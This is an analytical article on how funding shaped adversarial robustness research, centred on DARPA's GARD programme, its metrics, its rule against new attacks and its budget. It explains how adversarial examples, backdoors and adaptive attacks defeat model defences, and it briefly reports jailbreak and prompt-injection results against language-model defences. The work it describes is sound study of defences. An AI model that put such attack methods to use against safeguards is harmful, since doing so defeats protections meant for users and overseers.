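# How funding and attention shaped adversarial robustness research

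## Adversarial robustness and who pays for research on it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct answers on inputs chosen to mislead it. Research on it became widely known through work on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one category from a fixed list, and then spread to speech, video and text. Defence agencies, civilian science agencies, foundations and technology companies have all paid for this research. It is hard to establish how far their money determined what researchers studied, because the same events could have drawn both researchers and funders to the subject.

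### Attacks and defences

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. AlexNet then labelled every altered picture they displayed as an ostrich. They called these pictures adversarial examples, meaning inputs altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. To make one, they picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the picture that would produce it. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time when noise made the digits hardly readable, but much fainter adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of the altered inputs also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so an attacker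 may not need access to the target model.

Researchers usually limit in advance how much an attacker may change an input. A change within that limit, measured for example by the largest change to any pixel, is called a bounded perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a common limit is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or 8 steps out of 256. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why such small changes can fool a model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A simple model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 inputs, so even a tiny ε can change the total substantially. Goodfellow and his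 colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like this simple model to share the weakness.

The limit makes results comparable, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within it. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Mozes, He and colleagues, 2023) relays a 2018 criticism that most work on adversarial examples dealt with abstract and unrealistic scenarios.

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it during training. Goodfellow's team made this practical with a method that computes an adversarial example in a single step; on handwritten digits, a model's error rate under that same attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used many small steps in place of one, which gives a stronger attack, and wrote the whole aim as one problem:

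$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, x a picture, y its correct label, S the set of permitted changes and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. In the inner maximum, the attacker chooses the worst permitted change δ. In the outer minimum, training searches for the parameters that do best on average against that choice. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Their models reached 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, and the researchers concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach". For comparison, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner trained for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) classified 95% of unaltered pictures correctly.

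A robust accuracy figure means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The figure also depends on how hard anyone has tried to break the defence. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. Some defences, for example, compress each picture before classifying it. Standard attacks work backwards through the model to find which pixel changes raise the loss. Compression blocks that calculation, so the defence looks strong. Athalye and colleagues ran the picture forwards through the compression as usual, but treated the compression as if it did nothing on the way back. This is a fair approximation because a compressed picture looks much like the original. With this method and another for randomised defences, they cut accuracy to 0% against a family of similar defences, the best of which had kept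 over 60% in its designers' tests.

Adversarial examples attack a model after it has been trained, whereas poisoning corrupts the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, often planted by poisoning, that a chosen trigger sets off. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that read stop signs as speed limits whenever a particular sticker was on them. Ordinary testing does not expose such a backdoor because the network performs well on the user's own test data. Their backdoor also partly survived retraining for another task, after which the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average.

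### From spam filters to broken defences

Research on adversarial attacks began before deep networks became the usual target. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a filter while keeping it readable. They had a stake in the earlier date, since Biggio had worked on such attacks before the shift to deep networks. But Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also cite the 2004 work, along with a precursor from 1988. Poisoning has a similar history in computer security, with attacks on worm detection in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008.

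The vulnerability was already known by 2013, but deep networks were a new target. They had recently become the best available image classifiers, and people were talking about putting them into cars and face-recognition systems. In December 2017, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject from the previous two years and complained that many of the newcomers were rediscovering what researchers in the older field already knew.

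Many of these papers proposed defences, but most performed poorly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and found that none withstood an attacker who knew how the method worked. The best one, which added randomness to the network, forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, but the changes were still too small to see. Several methods had looked good only because their designers had tested them on handwritten digits, an unusually easy case. Seven of the ten had been published without code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them before testing them.

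In February 2018, Athalye and colleagues published the result that came to represent the period. They tested nine defences from papers accepted for that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Before the conference had met, they defeated six completely and one partly, each under the threat model its own designers had set. The two they did not defeat both used adversarial training, and the stronger, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. The sample was small and left out defences that come with a mathematical proof. Two of the three attackers had also broken the ten detectors, so much of the evidence against defences came from a small group. A small group was enough, because a defender has to show that no attack works and a single working attack disproves that.

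In early 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early research for the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* quotes the agency as saying that the field "now appears increasingly pessimistic" about finding effective defences. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gave the public the example of a self-driving car whose software mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Vassilev and colleagues describe a more modest experiment, the nearest match in the research literature, in which black and white stickers on road signs fooled a sign classifier.

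### Who pays, and how they choose

The acknowledgements of the two attack papers indicate who funded the work. Carlini and Wagner thank the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, Intel, Qualcomm and the Hewlett Foundation. Athalye and colleagues thank the National Science Foundation (NSF), Qualcomm and the Hewlett Foundation. Two papers with overlapping authorship thus drew on a defence agency, a civilian science agency, a private foundation and two companies, which choose projects in different ways.

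DARPA funds research to create something it wants. A programme manager frames a problem, and the agency publishes a solicitation with objectives and often numerical targets. Companies and universities bid, and DARPA holds the winners, which it calls performers, to the terms. GARD aimed to produce a theory of defence, defences against broad classes of attack, and a testbed for measuring them. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity does similar work for the US intelligence agencies. Some defence funding is less closely directed. The Air Force award behind the 2017 paper, for example, came from a scheme for university research that leaves academics more freedom over what they publish from year to year.

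At NSF, researchers usually propose the ideas. Other scientists rate the proposals, and NSF staff use those ratings to decide which to fund. NSF also issues calls on particular themes, but reviewers can only reward what their field already considers good work, so the money probably goes to topics that already have some standing.

Foundations can enter a field early and leave it quickly because they have fewer people to convince. A programme officer who thinks a subject matters can seek out a researcher and recommend a grant without an open competition. The Hewlett Foundation's money came indirectly, through the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, so the foundation chose the centre's broad subject and left the choice of individual projects to others.

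Companies fund university groups, as Intel and Qualcomm did here, and also employ their own researchers. Three Google researchers wrote the 2014 paper on fast attacks, and several of the people who made the ostrich pictures also worked at Google. The usual motive is a business need, such as keeping a spam filter working while spammers study it. That motive is weaker in a company's research laboratory, where staff may have wide freedom to choose their topics, so a paper from Google is poor evidence that Google's products needed the result.

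### Whether money leads attention or follows it

Funding for a topic and the number of papers on it can rise together for different reasons. The funding may come first, if a funder announces a programme and researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else take the contract and train students in the subject. The papers may come first, if programme managers and review panels notice them and then fund more work. Or both may respond to the same events. For example, the success of deep image classifiers made their failures interesting to study and alarming to a defence ministry. The relationship can also change over time, since a programme that began in response to existing interest may sustain the topic after researchers would otherwise have moved on. Ending a grant changes what people study only if the funding was drawing researchers to the topic or keeping them there.

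Timing is the easiest evidence to get. The surge that Biggio and Roli counted began more than a year before DARPA announced GARD, so GARD cannot have caused it. Earlier funding could have helped. Under the agencies' numbering conventions, the award numbers date the Air Force award to fiscal year 2012 and the NSF award to 2015. The Air Force grant therefore predates the ostrich pictures and cannot have been a response to them; the grant-holders put existing money towards a topic that had since become interesting. The researchers, rather than the funder, seem to have chosen the topic, though the terms of the award would be needed to check whether attacks on learning systems were part of the plan from the start. Dates are also imperfect evidence of cause. Bids, contracts and experiments take time, so a programme may not affect published papers until a year or two after its announcement. Researchers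 who expect funding may also change topic before it arrives, in which case the papers come first even though the money is the cause.

The wording of a funding call shows what the funder had been reading and what it wanted to change. A funder that repeats the field's own examples and measures is probably following the field, while one that asks for work few people were doing is at least trying to lead it. DARPA did some of each in its announcement. It complained that existing defences failed against attacks they were not designed for, which the attack papers had just shown. It also asked for defences against the many attacks possible in a given scenario, when researchers usually fixed one kind of perturbation and one limit. But a call is evidence only of what the funder intended. Bidders can describe work they were already doing in the funder's vocabulary, and the wording alone does not show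 whether they did.

A more direct way to measure funding's effect is to compare what a group published before and after its award to see whether it changed topic. However, funders prefer applicants with a record in the subject, so many winners will already have been working on it, and some of those who did switch would have done so anyway. The best comparison is with applicants who narrowly missed out on a grant, but funders seldom publish their names, which leaves the weaker comparison with similar researchers who had no such grant. Acknowledgements add another difficulty, because when a paper thanks four funders, as the 2017 paper does, readers cannot tell which of them, if any, the work depended on.

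Comparing a funded topic with a similar unfunded one helps separate the effect of funding from the effect of events that drove both funding and research. The comparison should use each topic's share of all machine learning papers, because the whole field was growing and nearly every topic gained papers. In a hypothetical case, the funded topic rises from 2% to 3% of the field while the unfunded one rises from 2% to 2.5%. If the same events affected both equally, the remaining half a percentage point can be attributed to the funding. A suitable second topic is hard to find because it should have been equally exposed to the news, new datasets and new kinds of model, but have had no comparable funding. With four kinds of funder active, few topics qualify. The two topics may also compete for researchers. If the funding programme draws researchers away from the unfunded topic, that topic's share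 falls and the difference overstates how much the funding added.

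## What DARPA's GARD solicitation asked for

DARPA invited bids on 12 February 2019 with *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, a 52-page announcement numbered HR001119S0026, which is the fullest record of what the agency wanted. In it, DARPA explained what it thought was wrong with the field, divided the work among bidders, set numerical targets and listed the subjects it would not fund.

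### The diagnosis

DARPA first called the field increasingly pessimistic in a notice of 24 January, which MeriTalk, a news site on US government technology, reported at the time. DARPA repeated the remark in its February announcement and gave three reasons. Attackers needed less and less knowledge of the models they attacked, new attacks soon defeated each new defence, and recent theoretical work suggested that deep networks might always be vulnerable to such attacks. Besides its complaint about narrow defences, DARPA objected that nobody had a general theory of why models were vulnerable, and that researchers often judged robustness by simple measures with little bearing on security.

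DARPA singled out adversarial training as promising. A model trained this way should resist any attack that stays within a chosen limit on the size of the change, however the attacker finds that change. But training was slow, and it protected only against changes measured in the way the designer had picked in advance. A model that withstands a small change to every pixel may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a great deal. DARPA was following the field in this assessment. Athalye and colleagues had noted both problems a year earlier, reporting that adversarial training was difficult on ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs, and gave limited protection under other measures of change.

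DARPA refused to fund work that would mainly bring "evolutionary improvements to current practices" or research devoted solely to stopping specific attacks. Bidders had to address whole classes of threat. DARPA wanted theory that explained what makes a system defensible, and tests that showed which defence works best in a particular situation with the computing power available.

### How DARPA divided the work

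DARPA planned to fund several teams to work on theory, defences or both. The theorists would look for the causes of vulnerability, devise measures of robustness and calculate the trade-offs of a defence in a given situation. The defence teams would build and test working methods, which DARPA called "the heart of the GARD program". One other organisation would build the testbed, the software for running attacks against the defences, and DARPA expected it to be released as open source. That organisation could not also hold a theory or defence contract, because DARPA did not want any organisation to evaluate its own work. A separate government evaluator would design the test scenarios, each with its own threat model.

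The programme was to last 48 months:

- **Phase 1, 12 months.** Defences for a single sensor, such as one camera or one microphone.
- **Phase 2, 18 months.** Defences for several sensors of one kind, such as a group of cameras. Tests would add backdoors, combined attacks and black-box attacks, in which the attacker can send inputs to the model and see its outputs.
- **Phase 3, 18 months.** Defences for mixed sensors, such as video with sound, and defences that adapt during an attack. Tests would add white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model in full.

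Academic researchers usually assumed a white-box attacker. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences, and the designers of each had claimed it could withstand one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, advised researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a designer cannot count on keeping an algorithm secret. DARPA listed white-box attackers among the conditions that GARD should consider, but they first appear in its schedule in phase 3. Starting with easier attackers may have helped teams begin work on unfamiliar kinds of input, but a defence that relied on secrecy could have passed the programme's tests for the first 30 months.

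Every defence team had to work on still images and also choose audio, video or both. Text was optional, listed alongside infrared, laser ranging and a type of experimental vision hardware. The closest the main work came to language was transcribing speech from a limited vocabulary, which DARPA planned for the later audio tests. These priorities reflected the research of the time. DARPA observed that most work on adversarial examples concerned still images and that the literature on audio was a fraction of the size. Requiring images also gave all the teams a common test, although DARPA did not cite that as a reason.

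For images, the agency asked for work that few researchers were doing. It complained that many studies used datasets too simple to test large defences, and it required data on the scale of ImageNet. Teams had to handle tasks beyond classification, such as locating objects or predicting what would happen next, and report how much computation their defences used. At least one test in each phase would take place in the physical world, where an attacker might put stickers on a street sign but could not edit the digital image.

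DARPA asked for defenses against physical attacks on audio systems, though it acknowledged that nobody had yet published one, and against attacks on several sensors at once, which it acknowledged were still hypothetical. The agency was clearly trying to lead research in these areas.

### The two metrics

DARPA measured a defence by comparing four accuracy figures. N is the accuracy of an undefended model when nobody is attacking it, and P is its accuracy under attack. B is the accuracy under attack with an existing defence, called the baseline, and M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence. DARPA's example of a baseline was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The two main metrics were the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD):

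$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}\qquad\qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

DFOM is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence wins back, so a perfect defence scores 1. DIBD compares the accuracy won back by the new defence with the accuracy won back by the baseline. A score of 2 means that the new defence recovers twice as much. DARPA asked for scores above these levels:

| Phase | DFOM, all inputs | DIBD, still images | DIBD, sound and video |
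|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

An invented example shows how the metrics behave. Suppose an image classifier is right 90% of the time without an attack and 5% of the time under attack. The baseline defence raises the second figure to 45% and a new defence raises it to 60%. Then N = 0.90, P = 0.05, B = 0.45 and M = 0.60, which gives

$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{0.60-0.05}{0.90-0.05}\approx 0.65 \qquad\qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{0.60-0.05}{0.45-0.05}\approx 1.38$$

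The new defence meets both targets for phase 1 and misses both for phase 2. A perfect defence, which would restore accuracy to the full 90%, would have a DFOM of 1 but a DIBD of only 0.85 / 0.40, or about 2.1. It would still miss the phase 3 DIBD target for images, which is 3.

This is because DIBD equals the new defence's DFOM divided by the baseline's DFOM. A defence can hardly recover more accuracy than the attack removed, so the highest possible DIBD is 1 divided by the baseline's DFOM. A target of 3 is therefore achievable only if the baseline recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, and a target of 100 only if it recovers less than a hundredth, which in the invented example would be under one percentage point of accuracy.

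The CIFAR-10 results of Athalye and colleagues lead to a similar conclusion. An ordinary network reached 95% accuracy without an attack, and the Mądry defence reached 47% under attack. If the attack would reduce an undefended network's accuracy to zero, the Mądry defence recovers about 49% of the loss, and the ceiling on DIBD is about 2.0. A new defence would have to keep more than 94% accuracy under attack to meet the phase 2 target, and none could meet the phase 3 target. The DFOM target for phase 1 requires only 28.5% accuracy under attack, which the Mądry defence had passed before GARD began. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs. Adversarial training was harder to carry out on the larger ones that DARPA wanted, so a weaker baseline there would have left more room for improvement.

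DARPA did not explain why its DIBD targets for sound and video were so high. It probably expected the baselines for them to be almost useless, since so few people had worked on the problem. But DIBD is unstable when the baseline recovers almost nothing. With N and P as before, suppose the baseline raises accuracy from 5% to 5.5% and the new defence raises it to 55%. DIBD is then 100, although the new defence has recovered only 59% of the loss. If the baseline had reached 6%, which is five more correct answers on a test of 1,000 recordings, DIBD would have been 50.

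How much this mattered depends on whether a team had to meet both the DFOM and DIBD targets. DARPA wrote that it expressed its goals "using the DFOM or DIBD metrics", which suggests that either might be enough, but elsewhere it referred to "the DFOM and DIBD targets". If DFOM alone was enough, the impossible DIBD figures did no harm, but the phase 1 target for images was undemanding. DARPA also planned to consider the scores alongside other measures, including the amount of computation, energy use and the number of queries the attacker needed, so the table was closer to a guide for discussion than a set of pass marks.

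The solicitation is also ambiguous about how often a defence had to reach its targets. Scores vary with the inputs chosen for a test, so DARPA wanted results from many random samples and required the targets to fall "in the 90th percentile". Read literally, this would let a defence pass when only its best tenth of samples reached the target. DARPA may have meant that nine in ten samples should reach it, which is much stricter.

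### What DARPA ruled out

The announcement contains a list of subjects outside the programme, each with a short explanation.

| Excluded subject | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Data theft, privacy and model inversion (working out private training data from a model) | GARD concerned attacks that cause wrong behaviour by manipulating inputs |
| Robustness to general noise | An attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance |
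| Ordinary cybersecurity of systems that use machine learning | GARD concerned weaknesses that come from the model itself |
| Methods that only detect attacks | Detection may help but does not fully solve the problem |
| Attacks on military or other government systems, and work on military datasets | GARD was basic research under general assumptions |
| Game theory, AI strategy and agent models | These were broad problems for other programmes, though relevant methods were allowed |

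The argument about noise is sound but limited. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker can search for one directly. They add that a system that survives a determined attacker is also unlikely to fail by accident, so work on attacks should bring some protection against noise. The exclusion still fits poorly with the aim, stated in the same DARPA announcement, of making systems robust to the perturbations they meet in operation.

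DARPA excluded methods that only detect attacks. Carlini and Wagner had defeated ten such methods in 2017, which supported the exclusion. DARPA still welcomed detection as part of a larger defence, noting that a system that spots an attack early can respond, for example by refusing further input.

Keeping military data out made the research easier to publish. DARPA expected the work to count as fundamental research, which teams could publish without restriction, but warned that it would restrict results likely to reveal how military systems perform. Foreign organisations could also take part, subject to security and export rules. These terms suited universities and made it more likely that other researchers could use the results. They also meant that GARD would not test its defences on any system the armed forces used.

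DARPA seems to have become less open to game theory while it was preparing the call. According to Route Fifty, DARPA suggested game theory and AI strategy as possible sources of inspiration in its January notice. By 12 February, bidders could use methods from those subjects only if they could show the methods were relevant to GARD's own problems.

### The rule against new attacks

The most contestable restriction comes at the end of the solicitation's section on images, audio and video. DARPA stated that GARD would "rely exclusively on published attacks" and that funded teams were not to develop new ones for their research. The organisation running the testbed would maintain a library of published attacks and add others as they appeared. It could adapt them to a test, for example by turning a digital attack into a physical one. If a team needed unpublished attacks, the government would negotiate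 a change to that team's contracted work.

DARPA gave no reason for the rule, but several are plausible. The agency may have wanted its money to go to defences because attacks were plentiful and good defences were scarce. A shared library also lets evaluators compare teams on equal terms, and a team that designs its own attacks has a motive to make them weak. DARPA may also have been reluctant to fund published research on new ways to deceive AI systems.

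Both metrics depend on M, which depends on the attack used. In the invented example above, the new defence kept 60% accuracy under attack and met the phase 1 targets. Suppose someone designs an adaptive attack that cuts its accuracy to 25%. DFOM falls to 0.24 and DIBD to 0.5, so the defence misses both targets and does worse than the baseline. A test that used only the older attack would not have shown this. DARPA knew that weak attacks could distort a score, and warned that people could game another of its measures, N − M, by pairing a weak attack with a weak defence.

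Six days after the announcement, leading researchers gave the opposite advice in a guide by Carlini and colleagues. One of them was Mądry, whose defence DARPA had named as a baseline. They argued that researchers had tuned the existing attacks to existing defences, so those attacks might fail against a new defence even if it was weak. They called testing a defence only against attacks that ignore its design "of very limited utility". They advised designers to ask why known attacks fail and then customise them or, if necessary, invent new ones. A GARD team that followed the rule to the letter could not have invented new attacks.

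Later work gives DARPA's rule some support. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used well-known techniques to weaken all thirteen recent defences they examined. One of the thirteen keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. This blocks the standard attack's calculation, as compressing the picture does. Against such defences, Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying other known methods, including attacks that need only the model's outputs. Published techniques may therefore have been enough for GARD, if someone could tailor them to each defence.

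Tailoring attacks to each defence was the hard part, however, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. Almost all of the defences' designers had tried their own adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues found that a common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one. A library of published attacks makes that mistake easy. DARPA allowed the testbed team to adapt attacks to a scenario, but it did not mention adapting them to a defence or say what counted as a new attack. If a familiar method with a different loss function counted as new, the rule against new attacks excluded much of what Tramèr and colleagues did; otherwise it was fairly mild.

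Software can do some of the work of tailoring attacks to defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that builds an attack for each defence from known components. Its developers compared it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on 24 defences. For ten defences it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples, and for the rest it did as well or better. A testbed could have used such a tool without any performer inventing an attack, although this one appeared two years after DARPA's call. The results do not show that the tool finds everything a skilled attacker would.

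Defences still need to be tested with adaptive attacks now that research no longer focuses on images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports tests of twelve defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse), and others were meant to stop prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). In the original evaluations, attacks almost never succeeded against most of the twelve. General search methods tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. As in 2020, the attackers mainly used familiar methods, carefully adapted.

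The rule also conflicted with DARPA's ambitions. It mattered least for still images, which had dozens of published attacks, and most for physical audio attacks and attacks on several sensors, where DARPA wanted defences but the literature had no attacks to test them with. DARPA foresaw such shortages, since it offered to renegotiate the work, but a team that had to negotiate before building an attack had a reason to stay with images.

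DARPA could have kept most of the rule's advantages by paying a separate team to break the defences. This would have been a small structural change, because DARPA had already separated the testbed from the defence work. In 2025 it did something similar in another programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA (2025) told bidders that it wanted a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, to use novel techniques against AI on the battlefield. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (DARPA, 2025) adds that the selected performers would together form that team. SABER pays for new attacks and for work on military systems, both of which GARD excluded. This does not prove that DARPA came to regret the earlier rule, because SABER assesses systems intended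 for use and GARD was basic research on defences.

### From the announcement to the research

The announcement is good evidence of what DARPA intended in February 2019, but the programme did not have to follow it exactly. By June 2020, the documentation for Armory, the testbed built for GARD, described a speaker-identification test that allowed for black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks. If GARD started in December 2019, as DARPA told bidders to assume, this was still phase 1, well before DARPA had planned to introduce white-box attacks. The documentation does not establish that anyone ran such attacks on a GARD defence.

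The agency's public language had also changed by the end of the following year. DARPA (2021) quoted Bruce Draper, who was by then leading GARD, as saying that technology improves when people are free to "take a run at things", as they are in cryptography. Google Research had supplied a set of deliberately broken defences so that researchers could practise finding the faults, a skill that the 2019 rule seemed to discourage. DARPA may have relaxed the rule or may always have read it narrowly, and only the contracts could show which.

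The announcement is weaker evidence that DARPA changed what anyone studied. Bidders had two weeks to submit an optional summary, in which DARPA asked for preliminary results, and about eight weeks to submit a full proposal. DARPA also wanted proposals to show deep knowledge of the field and its major players. These terms favoured groups that were already working on adversarial examples and might have published new defences for image classifiers without DARPA's money. A team that had worked only on images and then took up physical attacks on audio would be stronger evidence of DARPA's influence, because DARPA asked for that work when, by its own account, nobody had published any.

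## What GARD spent and what it delivered

In March 2019, while bidders were writing their proposals for GARD, DARPA asked Congress for $17.2 million to fund the programme in fiscal 2020, which began that October. *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), the basic research volume of DARPA's yearly budget justification, lists that request and $6.1 million for fiscal 2019. The Pentagon later requested $10 million for fiscal 2024 and, because the work was finishing, nothing for fiscal 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*.

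### The budget

This series has no figures for fiscal 2021 to 2023, when the teams did much of their work, so it is not enough to estimate the total. The known figures are also plans, and DARPA may have spent different amounts. In March 2019, no team had a contract yet, and Congress could still change the amount for 2020.

GARD may also have drawn on DARPA's applied research budget. DARPA pays for some programmes from both its basic and its applied research money. Human-Machine Symbiosis, for example, appears in DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019), an applied research volume for the same year, with a note that a companion effort had basic research funding. DARPA mentioned no applied companion in its basic research entry for GARD, but a later budget could have added one. DefenseScoop does not specify which part of the budget the $10 million belonged to.

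GARD's budget was ordinary for a DARPA programme. For fiscal 2020 the agency requested similar sums for World Modelers ($17.5 million), which aimed to warn of crises such as food shortages, and for Machine Common Sense ($16.8 million). GARD made up about 8% of the $221 million that DARPA requested for mathematics and computer science that year. The agency requested more for two applied programmes on making AI dependable: $26.1 million for Explainable Artificial Intelligence, on systems that can give reasons for their conclusions, and $25.6 million for Assured Autonomy, on safety guarantees for autonomous machines that learn.

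DARPA attributed the overall rise in its basic research budget request to an expansion of its AI work. Because GARD's budget grew while the agency was spending more on AI in general, that growth is poor evidence that DARPA ranked adversarial attacks above other problems.

In the budget entry, DARPA described GARD as an extension of an earlier programme, Lifelong Learning Machines, and at one point called it RAIAD, apparently a discarded name. It planned to look for the causes of vulnerability and develop measures of robustness in 2019, then build defences and a testbed with "challenge problems, attack simulation, and open competitions" in 2020. An open competition could have made up for the rule against new attacks in GARD's call for bids by bringing in outsiders to break the defences. When DARPA publicised the testbed in 2021, it invited researchers to download the tools but did not mention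 a competition.

### The teams

HigherGov, a website that compiles US government award records, lists two of the university agreements. *HR00112020003* covers the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, and *HR00112020007* covers the University of Maryland.

| University | First commitment | Later total | First end date | Later end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $174,000 | $3,088,765 | 6 December 2020 | 16 February 2024 |
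| University of Maryland | $186,000 | $3,077,884 | 12 December 2020 | 15 May 2024 |

Each agreement had a base period of 12 months, the planned length of phase 1, which puts the start of both in December 2019. DARPA committed about 6% of the eventual sum at first and the rest as it extended the work. This arrangement lets an agency drop a project before spending much on it, but it can mislead anyone who measures research funding from award records. Counting only the first commitments would give $360,000 for two agreements that grew to $6.2 million.

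The University of Maryland's two announcements give its award as $3.1 million and $3.2 million. *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* lists six professors on the four-year project, which Tom Goldstein led. If they shared the money equally, each had about $130,000 a year, probably enough for one or two doctoral students after the university's overheads. That could keep a group working on a subject, but it is unlikely to have made six professors give up their other research.

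The Maryland team's project was titled "Repelling Evasion and Poisoning Attacks: A Principled Way Forward", according to University of Maryland's *Associate Perotto Professor Tom Goldstein receives $3.2 M DARPA Award*. The team planned to defend systems against both evasion, which means altering the inputs of a trained model, and poisoned training data. It wanted defences that performed well in tests and, for certain attacks, came with a mathematical proof that the attack could not succeed. It also planned theoretical work building on earlier research by Goldstein and his colleague John Dickerson.

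The plan offers mixed evidence on whether DARPA changed what the team studied. The theoretical work continued existing research, but Goldstein also promised to examine copyright detectors and stock-market bots, whose security, as far as he knew, nobody had studied. DARPA had not listed either among the subjects it wanted, so the researchers seem to have brought these topics to the programme themselves, though the money may have made it possible to pursue them.

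Another team, from Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked on object detection, in which a model locates and labels the objects in a picture. Intel described the award as a "four-year, multimillion-dollar" effort and gave no exact sum. In the first phase, the team planned to use "spatial, temporal and semantic coherence" to protect detectors for still images and video. Intel did not explain the method further, but the phrase suggests checks on whether the parts of a scene fit together. For example, a detector could flag a stop sign that turns into a bird for one frame of a video, or a boat in the middle of a motorway. Such checks make an attack harder because the attacker has to cause a mistake that fits the rest of the scene, but an attack can still succeed. An adversarial T-shirt like the one Intel pictured in its announcement stays in view from frame to frame and could cause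 the same mistake each time.

This work fitted DARPA's request for tasks beyond classification and inputs other than still images. The threat was mostly hypothetical at the time, and Georgia Tech acknowledged that there were no known real-world attacks on object detectors.

Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine learning spoofing* overstates Intel's role. It calls Intel the prime contractor for all of GARD and says Intel manages it with Georgia Tech, but Intel claimed only to lead one team. The article also relays a report that 15 other organisations would take part, including IBM, SRI International, Johns Hopkins University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

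Bruce Draper, the DARPA programme manager, gave a similar count in *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative podcast episode: "I think we have 15 partners in GARD." He said that universities did most of the research, while IBM, Two Six Technologies and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, did most of the testing work.

Draper was at least the second person to run the programme. DARPA named Hava Siegelmann as programme manager in the 2019 call for bids, and Draper had replaced her by December 2021. DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a summary from the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing, lists him as still the project lead in May 2022. ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) quoted Alvaro Velasquez on GARD's aims and called him a DARPA programme manager, but it is unclear whether he had taken over GARD.

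### The public tools

On 21 December 2021, DARPA announced that researchers could download a testbed, a software library, a dataset and training materials from GARD. It credited them jointly to Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research.

The library is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which Draper described as a tool for people who build AI systems. It is written in Python and gives models, attacks and defences a common interface. Once a developer has connected a model to the interface, they can run the library's attacks on the model or add one of the library's defences. Draper hoped companies would adopt the interface widely, so that when someone found a new attack, others could write a defence and every user could install it quickly.

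ART is only partly a result of GARD. Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that the programme improved a toolbox IBM already had. DARPA paid for more datasets and evaluation methods, and he credited university teams with most of the algorithms that GARD supplied through the library. ART also covers extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers, and inference, in which an attacker works out facts about the training data. GARD's call had excluded data theft and privacy, so the programme probably contributed little to these parts.

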